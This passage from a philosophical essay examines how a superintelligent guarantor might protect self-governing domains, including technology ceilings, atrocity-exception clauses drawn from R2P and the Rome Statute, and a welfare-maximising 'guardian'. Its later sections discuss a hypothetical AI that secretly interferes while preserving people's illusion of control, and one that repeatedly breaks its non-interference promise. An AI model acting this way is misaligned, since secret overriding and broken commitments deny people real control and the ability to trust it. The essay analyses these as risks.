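The residents can do most of the inspecting themselves. A domain that makes no advanced chips has to import them, so its customs officers could keep a count that the guarantor checks from outside. Because the guarantor also protects the neighbouring domains, it could stop people from moving restricted work there, but only by holding all of those domains to the same technology ceiling, including any that never wanted one. Like the ban on rivals, a ceiling can be enforced unobtrusively only while the dangerous work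 needs rare equipment. After that, enforcement would require wider surveillance, and whether that would be justified depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### What the residents come to depend on

The Amish can live without much modern technology because the people around them use it. They rely on outsiders for hospitals, paved roads and hired drivers, and the United States defends them. A domain under a low technology ceiling would also depend on outsiders, and for more important things.

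Medicine is probably the most serious case. In a domain of ten million people, roughly 90,000 would die each year. If medicine beyond the ceiling could prevent half of those deaths, the ceiling would result in 45,000 preventable deaths a year. The exception clause for massacres in the earlier example saved an average of 90 lives a year. On these invented figures, most residents would not think any plausible gain in self-rule justified the ceiling.

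Outsiders could supply the medicines but keep the machines that design them. That would save most of the lives, but the supplier could then threaten to stop. A written duty to supply, large stockpiles and more than one supplier would weaken the threat but would not prevent a slower kind of dependence. After three generations without chip engineers, residents might have the legal power to lift the ceiling but nobody who could tell them what would happen if they did. To avoid this, the domain would do well to keep sending some students abroad.

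Supporters of the ceiling can reply that a domain facing a superintelligence was never going to be independent, because its own weapons and computers would not have protected it from the guarantor. This is true, but the guarantor might fail, leave or neglect the domain, and residents would then be much better off if they could make their own antibiotics.

### People born under the ceiling

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had weighed the parents' wishes and ignored those of the children, who might want to become pianists or astronauts. A large majority of people who grow up Amish choose baptism as adults. They may be content, or they may have had little preparation for any other life, and we can't tell which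 from the baptism rate alone.

Every child in the protected domain would be in a similar position. An entrenched ceiling is the hardest kind to defend to them, because they didn't choose it and can't repeal it. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could bind the next. Using the mortality tables of 1789, he calculated that a law should lapse after 19 years, when most of the adults alive when it was made would be dead. People live longer now, so the same reasoning would give thirty years or more.

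But children never agree to the absence of a ceiling either, and without one they bear the risk that somebody builds a hostile superintelligence. A later generation can raise a ceiling that was too low, although it can't recover the lost years, whereas it may be impossible to undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence.

That is a good reason for a ceiling that residents can lift only slowly, for instance by two votes several years apart, with a new vote due in each generation, but not for a permanent one. If lifting the ceiling would endanger other domains, even two large majorities of residents would not be enough, because the neighbours' children did not agree to the risk.

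Any technology ceiling would do little to prevent Case A. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes.

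## Stopping atrocities when human institutions fail

A sufficiently powerful guarantor could probably have stopped the killing in Rwanda, and many people who want a domain to govern itself would still have wanted the guarantor to stop it. On this view, the guarantor may interfere despite its promise when the aim is to stop mass killing or comparable crimes. Neyman's night-watchman also has a duty to prevent genocide, and Walzer would let outsiders stop a massacre. This view adds the condition that the residents' own institutions must first have had a chance to act and failed.

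After the massacres of the 1990s, diplomats and lawyers tried to write a rule for when states may intervene in other states to stop atrocities. Their texts are the best available models for an exception clause, although the drafters were thinking of interveners who were slow, reluctant and likely to get people killed.

### Six tests for military force

In 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, challenged governments to agree on when outsiders may override a state's sovereignty to protect its people. Canada set up a commission of twelve to work out an answer. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) treats sovereignty as a responsibility. A state must protect its own people, and if it is "unwilling or unable" to do so, the responsibility passes to other states. They may use military force only if they meet six criteria:

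1. *Just cause.* Large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing is happening or about to happen.
2. *Right intention.* The main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering.
3. *Last resort.* The interveners have explored every peaceful option and have good reason to think that none would work.
4. *Proportional means.* The operation is no larger, longer or more intense than it must be to protect people.
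5. *Reasonable prospects.* It has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than staying out.
6. *Right authority.* The proper body, preferably the UN Security Council, has approved it.

Case A would meet the first test even though nobody outside the border is in danger. The commission also made no distinction between a government that kills and one that lets others kill. It included natural disasters if the government can't or won't cope and many people may die. But it excluded military coups, systematic racial discrimination and the jailing of political opponents, which outsiders could answer with sanctions but not military force.

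World leaders adopted a narrower version in the UN General Assembly's *World Summit Outcome* of 16 September 2005. Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, the leaders say they are ready to act through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect their people.

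These paragraphs omit the six criteria and natural disasters. The leaders also left out the commission's suggestion of turning to the General Assembly or a regional organisation if the Security Council refused to act. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes the result as a political commitment based on states' existing legal obligations.

The change from "unwilling or unable" to "manifestly failing" matters more for a superintelligence than it did for diplomats. An outsider can judge a government unwilling before anyone has died, perhaps from evidence that only the outsider understands, but a failure is manifest only if other people can see it. If a guarantor's clause uses "manifestly failing", the guarantor has to show humans why it thinks a massacre is coming, with evidence they can check.

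### Complementarity and subsidiarity

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a more exact test. Under its rule of *complementarity*, the Court takes a case only when national courts have failed to deal with it. The text, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Rome Statute Art. 17*, requires the Court to stay out if a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case, has investigated it and genuinely decided not to prosecute, or has already given the accused a proper trial. The Court must also decline cases that are not grave enough.

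Article 17 defines the two kinds of failure. A state is *unwilling* if it is shielding the accused, or if its proceedings are so delayed or biased that it evidently does not intend to bring the person to justice. It is *unable* if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it can't obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise carry out the proceedings.

A guarantor's clause could use these tests, because they concern conduct that outsiders can document. But lawyers wrote them for trials, which take place after the killing. A three-month delay may be reasonable in a prosecution, but it would have covered nearly the whole Rwandan genocide. The Court also decides for itself whether a state has failed. A superintelligence with the same power would judge when its own promise had lapsed, as Britain did in Oude.

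*Subsidiarity* is the broader principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to handle it. At least where the European Union shares powers with its member states, its treaty lets it act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim by themselves and the Union can achieve it better. The second condition would hardly restrain a superintelligence, which could do nearly everything better. The test in the clause should therefore be only whether the residents' institutions are doing well enough to prevent the atrocity. Complementarity already works this way, since Article 17 does not consider whether the Court would hold a better trial.

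### Five steps for case A

In case A, the domain's government has closed the border and started killing a minority. A report by the UN Secretary-General on carrying out the 2005 commitment starts with the state's own duty, then covers outside help and finally collective action. A guarantor could follow the same order in five steps.

The guarantor can warn the government by saying what it has seen and what it will do if the killing continues. It can also publish the evidence so that residents can check it and officials can refuse to take part. A warning takes away little of the domain's self-rule, but it works only if the killers believe it. Taylor Seybolt's *Humanitarian Military Intervention* (2007) describes how the UN declared six Bosnian towns "safe areas" and stationed small units in them. This deterred Bosnian Serb forces from overrunning the towns for two years, but in 1995 the deterrent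 failed and they massacred the men and boys of Srebrenica. A guarantor that is clearly able to carry out its threat should deter killers more reliably.

**Help to local courts and police.** In a paper for the Stanley Center, Edward Luck calls helping states meet their obligations a "too often neglected" part of the 2005 commitment. In case A, though, the police may be among the killers. Rwandan police often sealed the exits of churches and schools before the soldiers arrived. But Seybolt recounts that a local police commander at Nayarushishi camp refused to let anyone kill the 8,000 to 12,000 people sheltering there, and they survived. So the guarantor should help the officials who resist, for instance by protecting a judge who orders prisoners released, and give nothing to a ministry that is organising the murders.

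**Safe passage out.** The guarantor opens a route for anyone who wants to leave. To avoid completing an expulsion, it should also record what the refugees owned, promise to bring them back, and protect those who stay while others are still leaving.

**Disarming without injury.** In northern Iraq in 1991, American and British troops used threatening manoeuvres to push the Iraqi army out of the area so that displaced civilians could come down from the mountains. According to Seybolt, they fired no shots. A superintelligence could presumably also disable an army's vehicles and ammunition. Disarming neighbours who kill with machetes is harder, because every farm has a machete. The guarantor would have to stand between people in hundreds of villages, which would look much more like an occupation.

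**Handing back control.** The commission wanted interveners "to do themselves out of a job". It held that an intervention suspends a state's sovereignty in practice but does not end it in law. It said overthrowing a government could not be an aim in itself, though interveners might have to disable the government's capacity to harm its people. In case A, the guarantor could disarm the units that did the killing and leave the parliament and the tax office alone. Its emergency powers should lapse on a fixed date unless humans renew them. But if the whole cabinet ordered the massacre, the residents need an election or a caretaker government before the guarantor can leave.

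### When force costs no lives

If soldiers are already killing people, it seems wrong to work patiently through five steps. The commission allowed interveners to skip any peaceful option that they had reasonable grounds to believe would fail. How long they should wait depends largely on how much harm the intervention would do.

Suppose that soldiers are killing *d* people a day and that a peaceful measure takes *T* days to show whether it works. Let *r* be the chance that it works, and *H* the harm of intervening, measured in equivalent deaths. Assume that an intervention would stop the killing at once. Intervening now costs *H*, while trying the peaceful measure first costs *Td* + (1 − *r*)*H*. It is better to try the peaceful measure first when

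*Td* < *rH*.

With 1,000 deaths a day, a wait of seven days and an even chance of success, waiting is justified only if *H*, the harm of intervening, exceeds 14,000 deaths. It is justified if intervening means an invasion that would kill 20,000 people. If the guarantor can disarm the soldiers without killing anyone, *H* consists only of the damage to self-rule. Someone who still wants to wait must think that this damage is worse than 14,000 deaths.

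Before the killing starts, *d* is zero, so the same formula favours waiting. The commission allowed interveners to act on clear evidence of a coming massacre, because otherwise they would have to stand by until genocide had begun. That argument is strong when an army needs weeks to arrive. A guarantor that can arrive within an hour could wait for much firmer evidence, which is a reason for a stricter trigger. But if killers might attack in hundreds of places at once, even an hour may be too long.

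The test of proportionality changes as well. The commission wanted intervention to affect a country's political system no more than strictly necessary. That effect usually matters less than the number of people killed when human armies intervene, but it becomes the main thing to measure when a guarantor kills nobody: how many institutions the guarantor took over, how widely it watched people and how long it stayed.

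A guarantor would almost always pass the test of reasonable prospects. The commission accepted that this test would probably rule out human intervention against any permanent member of the Security Council, or any other major power, however badly it treated its people. A guarantor could treat all domains alike, which is fairer. But human interventions have also been rare because they are expensive and dangerous. Without those constraints, only the terms of the clause would keep a guarantor's interventions rare.

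Another question is who should authorize the guarantor to intervene. In April 1994, two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, the UN Security Council voted to cut its force there to about 250 soldiers. A guarantor that needed permission from such a body might never get it. One compromise would let the guarantor hold the killers off for two days on its own judgement, then require approval to continue from a panel of humans drawn from several domains. The panel could still make the wrong decision, and people would die as a result.

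### What seventeen operations achieved

Seybolt examined seventeen military operations between 1991 and 1999 in northern Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda, Kosovo and East Timor to estimate whether each saved lives in the short term. He first found out what people were dying of, then compared death rates before and after the soldiers arrived. Next, he checked whether the soldiers did anything about the causes of death. If people in a refugee camp were dying of diarrhoea, for example, soldiers who supplied clean water get some of the credit for a fall in deaths. Finally, he estimated how many people would have died without the operation.

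Nine operations saved lives, four failed and four had mixed results. Two of the failures made matters worse, at least for a while. The results also varied with what the soldiers were trying to do, and some operations tried more than one thing:

| Aim | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help deliver aid | 7 | all saved lives |
| Protect aid operations | 8 | 4 succeeded |
| Protect the victims of violence | 7 | 1 clear success, 4 mixed, 2 failures |
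| Defeat the perpetrators | 5 | 4 defeated them, but only 3 saved lives |

Defeating killers worked more often than shielding their victims. Seybolt argues that this is because interveners prepare for a war when they set out to fight one, but tend to underestimate the task when they set out to protect civilians. This is discouraging for a human force that wants to do as little as possible, but it matters less for a guarantor so strong that even a half-hearted effort would overwhelm a militia.

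Who intervened also mattered. Seven of nine coalition operations saved lives, but none of the five run by the UN was a clear success. Seybolt blames the UN's lack of a standing army, its poorly equipped troops and its timidity once casualties rise. A superintelligence need not have these weaknesses.

The sample is small, though, and interveners mostly chose weak countries. Estimates of how many people would otherwise have died are also uncertain, and Seybolt draws only general conclusions from them. The figures still count against the idea that military force never saves lives, but we can learn much less from them about whether a country is better off twenty years later.

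### Rwanda

The killing in Rwanda began in hundreds of places within three days of the president's death on 6 April 1994, and most of the victims were dead within a month. Seybolt estimates that the rebel army that defeated the government saved 65,000 to 70,000 people. The few hundred remaining UN troops saved most of the 20,000 Tutsi who survived in the capital. A French force arrived in late June, secured Nayarushishi camp and helped save another 3,000 to 8,000 people in hiding. Together these operations saved roughly 100,000 people, while the killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000.

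Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN troops, later claimed that he could have stopped the genocide with 5,000 well-equipped soldiers. Seybolt doubts this, because Dallaire did not know enough about what was happening across the country and reinforcements would have taken too long to arrive. The political scientist Alan Kuperman concluded that a prompt intervention could have saved tens of thousands of people but not most of the victims. A superintelligence might not share these limits of knowledge and transport. Governments also lacked the will to act. A guarantor with a duty to stop genocide would have that will if its makers built the duty in successfully.

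More power would not have solved everything. The French safe zone protected everyone in it, including leaders of the genocide, who escaped to Zaire and regrouped among the refugees. According to Seybolt, their presence contributed to two civil wars that killed more than three million people, mostly through disease. A superintelligence could have caught them at the border, but it would then have had thousands of prisoners, and someone would have had to decide which were murderers and put them on trial.

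It is also unclear who counts as the failed local institution when ordinary people join in the atrocity. In *Can Might Make Rights?*, Sianghio (2022) argues that writers on intervention usually imagine a tyrant oppressing an unwilling population, and neglect atrocities with popular support. Sianghio's example is Rwanda, where he claims the government did not formally orchestrate the genocide as the Nazi state did. Seybolt reports that the government created the main militia and that officials coordinated massacres from the capital, which is hard to reconcile with Sianghio's claim. But both describe widespread participation by ordinary Hutu. If most residents support the killing, removing the government won't end the danger, and an early handover would return the survivors to the neighbours who attacked them.

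### Kosovo and the incentive to rebel

In Kosovo, Yugoslav forces had been fighting ethnic Albanian rebels for about a year when NATO began bombing in March 1999. According to Kuperman's figures, reported in the Carnegie Council's *Should We Stop the Next Genocide?* (2010), fewer than 2,000 people died in the first year of the war, including fighters on both sides, but 10,000 Albanians died in the eleven weeks after NATO intervened. The weekly death toll therefore rose more than twentyfold. Kuperman adds that the number of refugees reached 850,000 within a month.

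Yugoslav forces might have attacked the Albanians anyway, so the timing does not prove that the bombing caused all of this. But Seybolt also thinks NATO triggered the killing spree, and counts the bombing as one of the two operations that made matters worse. The immediate failure was a human one, because NATO was reluctant to risk ground troops and could not protect villages from the air. A guarantor that stopped the killers at once would have given them no time to retaliate.

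Kuperman's larger argument concerns *moral hazard*, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. The Albanian rebels had rifles against tanks and knew they could not win alone. On Kuperman's account, they started and escalated the war hoping that Western states would rescue them. A promise to stop atrocities could therefore provoke some by encouraging militants to rebel in the expectation of rescue. A government that expected intervention might also rush to wipe out a minority before outsiders arrived.

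Kuperman proposes that the United States stay out whenever the oppressed group provoked the violence and the state's response was roughly proportionate. The rule would still allow it to rescue people facing a massacre. Kuperman also accepts that some genocides, including the Holocaust, did not grow out of a civil war.

Critics dispute how often the theory applies. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that there was little evidence of more rebellions or mass killings since governments had endorsed the responsibility to protect. Rebels usually have other reasons to fight, and any who count on a rescue probably won't get one. In June 2025, the UN Secretary-General described responses to atrocities as "too little, too late, inconsistent, or undermined by double standards" (Global Issues, *Responsibility to Protect*, 2025).

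That reply is fairly persuasive about states but would not help a dependable guarantor. Let *q* be the chance of rescue, *V* what the militants gain politically if it comes, and *L* what they lose if it doesn't. They gain on average by provoking a massacre when

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

The more reliably a guarantor keeps its promise to rescue people, the more tempting it becomes for a group to provoke an attack on itself. If the chance of rescue is one in four, the gamble is worthwhile only if what the group would gain from rescue is worth more than three times what it would lose without it. At a 95 per cent chance, the gain need only be worth more than a nineteenth of the loss.

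The best way to remove the temptation is to reduce *V*. The guarantor should save lives without giving the rebels independence, territory or seats in the government. It should also disarm both sides and leave the political dispute unchanged. NATO did not do this in Kosovo, and Yugoslavia never governed the province again. Seybolt notes that after the war Albanians killed Serbs and drove others out, so a guarantor would have to protect the former oppressors as well.

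### Libya

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and the protests became a civil war. On 17 March, as government troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force. Air strikes began two days later and turned the troops back. NATO soon took command and kept bombing until rebels had taken the capital and killed Gaddafi in October.

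Many people at first considered NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya a model of the responsibility to protect. In a 2013 reassessment, Kuperman estimated that about 1,000 people had died before the intervention and that the Libyan government had been close to winning. He estimated that NATO's intervention made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. Defenders of the intervention reply that Gaddafi had threatened to hunt down his opponents house by house, and that nobody knows what his troops would have done in Benghazi. Both sides rely on assumptions about what would have happened without NATO. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the British government had failed to verify the threat to civilians, and that a mission to protect them had drifted into regime change.

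A superintelligence might have judged Gaddafi's intentions better and would have had less need to bomb anyone, but it could still have drifted, as the interveners did, from protecting civilians to defeating him. Civilians in rebel towns were in danger as long as Gaddafi commanded an army, so the interveners could always argue that protecting them required his defeat. A guarantor's clause could prevent this by requiring the superintelligence to hold the two sides apart and forbidding it to help either side win, though it might then have to stay between them for years.

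Libya's militias kept their weapons after 2011, and a second civil war began in 2014. A strong enough guarantor could have disarmed the militias, but it would then have been the only armed power in a country with hardly any working institutions, and people would have expected it to govern. Any rule that allows intervention after local institutions have failed has this weakness, because nobody is ready to take over from the guarantor.

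### Where an atrocity begins

Critics of an atrocity exception can object that "atrocity" has no fixed threshold. The commission declined to say how many deaths count as "large scale", reasoning that few real cases would be seriously disputed. Leaving the number open may be good enough for diplomats who argue about each case, but it is risky for a guarantor that would interpret the phrase for centuries and could cite a precedent for each small extension.

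A common reply is that lawyers have already listed the crimes. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it, committed with intent to destroy the group. It also lists eleven kinds of crime against humanity and several dozen war crimes. Such a list keeps a guarantor from treating bad schools or an unpopular religion as an atrocity.

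But the definitions still contain matters of degree. Murder is a crime against humanity only as part of a "widespread or systematic" attack on civilians, and the list ends with "other inhumane acts of a similar character". Intent to destroy a group is hard to prove while the killing is going on, which is why the commission required only large-scale killing, "with genocidal intent or not". The list is also much longer than the commission's grounds for using force. It includes apartheid and severe unlawful imprisonment, whereas the commission would not send soldiers to end racial discrimination or free political prisoners. A guarantor that could disarm a government for any crime on the list would have grounds to intervene often.

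It would be safer to choose a few of the listed crimes, such as extermination, enslavement and mass expulsion, and set a numerical threshold for each. The thresholds must exclude ordinary crime, because a domain of ten million people would have nearly 600 murders a year at about the world's average rate. The Rome Statute excludes ordinary crime by requiring that an attack on civilians follow the policy of a state or an organisation. A clause could likewise count only organised killings, and set the threshold at, say, 1,000 a year.

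A government might then kill 900 people every year, or 45,000 in fifty years, without triggering the clause. A second limit on deaths per decade would catch most of that. The guarantor could also have a lower threshold for a warning than for disarming an army, since a mistaken warning does much less damage. Whatever the limits are, some killings will fall below them. The clause would not protect an infant whose family kills it under a local custom, or a dissident whom the police murder in a cell.

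## A guardian that intervenes whenever welfare requires it

A guarantor could protect both the infant and the dissident if it intervened whenever that would make people better off. It would not need a threshold or have to wait for local courts to fail. "Guardian" is a better word for such a system, because it acts for the good of the people it looks after and keeps its promises only when doing so does good.

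### Deaths that an exception clause ignores

The case for a guardian starts from the idea that a preventable death is equally bad on either side of a border, whether it is caused by a soldier or a dirty well. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad while giving up little ought to do so, however far away the victim is. People who resist this usually say that living by it would require them to give up nearly everything they have. That objection has less force for a superintelligence, which could prevent a great many deaths while giving up almost nothing.

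Many preventable deaths can occur even in peacetime. At the world's average birth rate, a domain of ten million people has about 160,000 births a year. At the world's average death rate for young children, about 5,900 of those babies die before they are five, or roughly 37 in every 1,000. In the safest countries the rate is about 2 in 1,000, which here would be about 300 deaths. Suppose the domain's government refused the guarantor's vaccines and water engineers, which could save about 5,600 of these children. A guarantor that accepted this refusal, but would disarm the same government because of 1,000 organised killings a year, would be treating how people die as more important than how many die.

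Defenders of the narrower clause can answer that murder is a worse wrong than neglect. That is a good reason to punish murderers more severely, but it doesn't make a murdered child's death a greater loss than a child's death from measles.

A guarantor can offer vaccines without being a guardian, and most residents would presumably accept them. A guardian differs from other guarantors in what it does when the government or parents refuse, or when voters choose a policy that will get people killed.

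### Ruling openly and ruling in secret

Tegmark's scenarios include two such guardians. One is the benevolent dictator. In Conn's summary, everybody knows that this AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In *Life 3.0*, the dictator divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as learning, art or religion. Each sector has local rules, and universal rules forbid things like harming others. People can move between sectors, so this is rather like the Archipelago. But the AI sets the universal rules, and residents who come to dislike them can't vote the AI out.

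The protector god is nearly omniscient and omnipotent, and it secretly maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. In case A, the soldiers' trucks might fail to start and a list of names might go missing. In case C, a freezer might break down and spoil the pathogen. The residents would attribute these outcomes to luck or to their own good judgment.

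Tegmark points out that this guardian has to let some preventable suffering continue, because a world without accidents would reveal the guardian's presence. So it already sacrifices some lives to preserve residents' feeling of control. But residents could keep that feeling for centuries after losing actual control.

A benevolent dictator interferes openly, so it makes no promise of non-interference. A hidden guardian could make that promise and break it every week without losing anyone's trust, because no one would see it interfere.

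### What a promise weighs

The guardian's principle is *act-utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. An act-utilitarian has reasons to keep promises. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) explains that people plan around a promise, take comfort from it and suffer when it is broken, and that each kept promise supports a practice that benefits everyone. Residents who trust the guardian will probably report outbreaks sooner and spend less on hiding things from it.

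Even a small gain in welfare can outweigh these reasons. In 1930 W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good if kept, while breaking it would bring someone else 1,001, with any damage to trust already counted. An act-utilitarian must break the promise for that one extra unit, but Ross thought most people would require a much larger difference.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that people's ability to rely on each other matters so much that hardly any advantage justifies breaking a definite promise in an ordinary case. But a guardian with the power to prevent thousands of deaths would seldom face an ordinary case. Another objection is that nobody can measure good to one part in a thousand, and Liberman doubts that people's reactions to such abstract examples are reliable. But a superintelligence might measure good more precisely than people can, and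 so find more cases where breaking its word would do slightly more good than keeping it.

Promises that nobody can check are harder still for the act-utilitarian. In another of Ross's cases, a dying man hands over his property after being promised that it will go to a certain person, who knows nothing about it. If someone else would use the property better and no one will ever find out, the act-utilitarian should give it to that other person instead. A guardian that can hide its actions is usually in the same position, because no one would find out if it broke its promise not to interfere.

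### How trust runs down

A guardian might drift away from non-interference even when residents notice its breaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that it expects to save 1,000 lives through the residents' cooperation, values their trust accordingly, and assumes that a breach would destroy all of that trust. A disaster then threatens 1,200 people. The guardian breaks its promise to save them, expecting a net gain of 200 lives.

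The residents are alarmed but also grateful, and some trust survives. It is now worth 400 lives, so a case of 500 suffices next time. If every breach leaves 40 per cent of the trust that remained before it, then after *n* breaches the guardian will break its word to save any number of people greater than

1,000 × 0.4ⁿ.

Small disasters are also more common than large ones. Suppose a disaster threatening more than 1,000 people occurs once every fifty years on average, and halving that threshold doubles the frequency.

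| Breach | People at stake | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | more than 1,000 | 50 years |
| Second | more than 400 | 20 years |
| Third | more than 160 | 8 years |
| Fourth | more than 64 | 3 years |
| Fifth | more than 26 | 16 months |

After about 82 years, the promise no longer keeps the guardian from intervening in anything worse than a bus crash. For the first fifty years, residents would have had no sign that the promise was weak.

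A guardian with more accurate forecasts would not have kept its promise for longer. If it had foreseen that 40 per cent of the trust would survive, it would have counted the first breach as a loss of only 600 lives, so a disaster threatening 700 people would have been enough for it to intervene. The guardian also has not made a mistake by its own standard, since each breach saved more lives than the trust was worth.

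The drift depends on trust becoming less valuable as it runs out. If the last remaining trust is all that keeps residents from secretly building a rival superintelligence, it may be worth more than all the rest, and the guardian would stop intervening. Trust might also recover in the quiet decades. The residents can't tell which of these will happen, because only the guardian knows how much it values their trust.

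### Promises between utilitarians

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that promises would be impossible in a society whose members were all act-utilitarians and knew it. As Piper restates the argument in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, keeping a promise does good mainly by fulfilling the other person's expectation. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to keep a promise only if the other person expects it, but the other person should expect it only if the utilitarian has a reason to keep it. Each needs to know what the other thinks before forming a view, so no expectation arises.

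Suppose a guardian promises to stay out of the domain's hospitals. If residents expect it to keep its word, they will train doctors, and the guardian will then do the most good by staying out. If they expect it to step in, they won't train doctors, and it will then do the most good by stepping in. Either expectation would prove correct. The promise should settle which one residents form, but it can't, because they know the guardian will do whatever turns out best, just as it would have done without the promise.

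Singer replied that utilitarians have a reason to keep their word because the practice of promising is useful. Hodgson had anticipated this reply, arguing that people who form a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good have, to that extent, stopped being act-utilitarians. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, which covers the exchange, adds that a single breach does so little damage to the practice that a small benefit can outweigh it. That point is weaker for a guardian, because residents have only one and would presumably remember a breach.

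Liberman doesn't think the circle is a serious problem, because an existing convention gives people a reason to expect promises to be kept. Human residents have such a convention and would probably extend it to the guardian at first. But as they learned how it made decisions, they would have to interpret its promise as Singer interprets promises between utilitarians, as a statement that it will stay out as long as staying out is best, and that it currently expects staying out to be best. A superintelligence's forecast of its own conduct may well be useful, but residents still couldn't settle a dispute by reading the text of the guarantee.

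### Rescuers who mean well

Economists found a similar problem in government policy. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a policymaker who chooses the best available policy at each moment can leave society worse off than a fixed rule would, even if the policymaker knows what every policy will do and wants only what society wants. This problem is called *time inconsistency*, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

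One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose, with invented figures, that building there is worth 50 to the settlers, floods would cost them 200 and levees would cost the public 80. If settlers believed the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will pay 80 to prevent damage of 200. So they build, and society loses 30, even though the government made the best choice it could once the houses were there and everybody had correctly predicted it.

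In a simplified version of their mathematics, let *S* be social welfare, *π* how readily the guardian rescues people, and *x* how well residents prepare to look after themselves. The full effect of being readier to rescue is

d*S*/d*π* = ∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*).

The first term is the direct benefit of the rescue. The second is the harm done because people who expect rescue prepare less. When a disaster strikes, *x* is already fixed, so a guardian that chooses the best response at that moment considers only the first term. In time the residents may let their fire brigades and hospitals decline. The guardian will then correctly judge that they need it more than before.

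A kinder or cleverer guardian would not solve this problem, because it can arise even when the guardian's motives are good. Kydland and Prescott say of policymakers that the problem is "not that they are stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

But a guardian could be so powerful that, by its own measure, the problem disappears. The government in the example loses because levees are expensive. If the guardian can stop any flood at no expense, people can build where they like and nobody drowns. The residents still lose their ability to manage without it, but a guardian that counts only lives and happiness won't count that loss unless it expects to fail or leave one day.

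Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. A rule can still allow some help. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that a rule can be as blunt as "no flood relief, period" or can fix different responses to different circumstances in advance, as an exception clause does. Kydland and Prescott suggest a two-year delay before new rules take effect, which would be too long in a massacre. But a guardian that can declare an emergency whenever it sees one would again be deciding case by case.

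### Sen's theorem

A guardian that measures welfare by what people want, instead of by how they feel, can still override choices they care about. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, shows that this can happen even if each person is guaranteed very little liberty. Sen's examples of choices that should be yours, whatever a majority would prefer, are whether your walls are pink or white and whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

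Imagine a rule that ranks the options open to a society. It should meet three conditions:

- It works whatever people happen to prefer.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher. (This is the *Pareto principle*.)
- At least two people each have one private matter on which their own preference decides the ranking.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions and always leave an option that no other option beats. His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom later writers call the prude and the lewd. Either the prude reads it (*P*), the lewd reads it (*L*) or nobody does (*N*).

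| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *N* | *P* | *L* |
| Lewd | *P* | *L* | *N* |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if the prude had to read it.

1. *N* and *P* differ only in whether the prude reads the book, which is the prude's own business. The prude prefers *N*, so *N* beats *P*.
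2. *L* and *N* differ only in whether the lewd reads it. The lewd prefers *L*, so *L* beats *N*.
3. Both people prefer *P* to *L*, so by the Pareto principle *P* beats *L*.

*N* therefore beats *P*, *P* beats *L*, and *L* beats *N*, so whichever option the guardian chooses, it should have chosen another. If it lets each of them decide, the lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred *P*. If it follows their shared preference, it makes the prude read a book that the prude would rather not read. The proof also applies to two neighbouring domains, each with one internal matter that the guardian has promised to leave alone.

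The conflict arises only if people have nosy preferences, which a guardian could ignore. That is probably the right response, but the guardian would then no longer simply be giving people what they want, because it would have decided in advance that some matters belong to the person concerned. The prude and the lewd could also agree by contract that the prude will read the book and the lewd won't, though someone would have to check that the prude read all of it. The theorem has little bearing on case A, since a massacre is not a private matter.

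The conflict also arises on the *republican* account of freedom, which says that people are unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A benevolent guardian with unlimited discretion would therefore leave its residents unfree, however rarely it acted. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that republican freedom is formally very similar to Sen's conception of freedom and leads to a version of the same paradox.

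### Can a guardian be made to keep its word?

Utilitarians usually reply by applying the test of good consequences to rules rather than to single acts. This view is called *rule-consequentialism*, and Liberman examines Brad Hooker's version of it. On his version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would do the most expected good, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. Hooker thinks such a code would require people to keep promises even when this does no good, because people allowed to break useless promises would too easily persuade themselves that a burdensome promise is useless.

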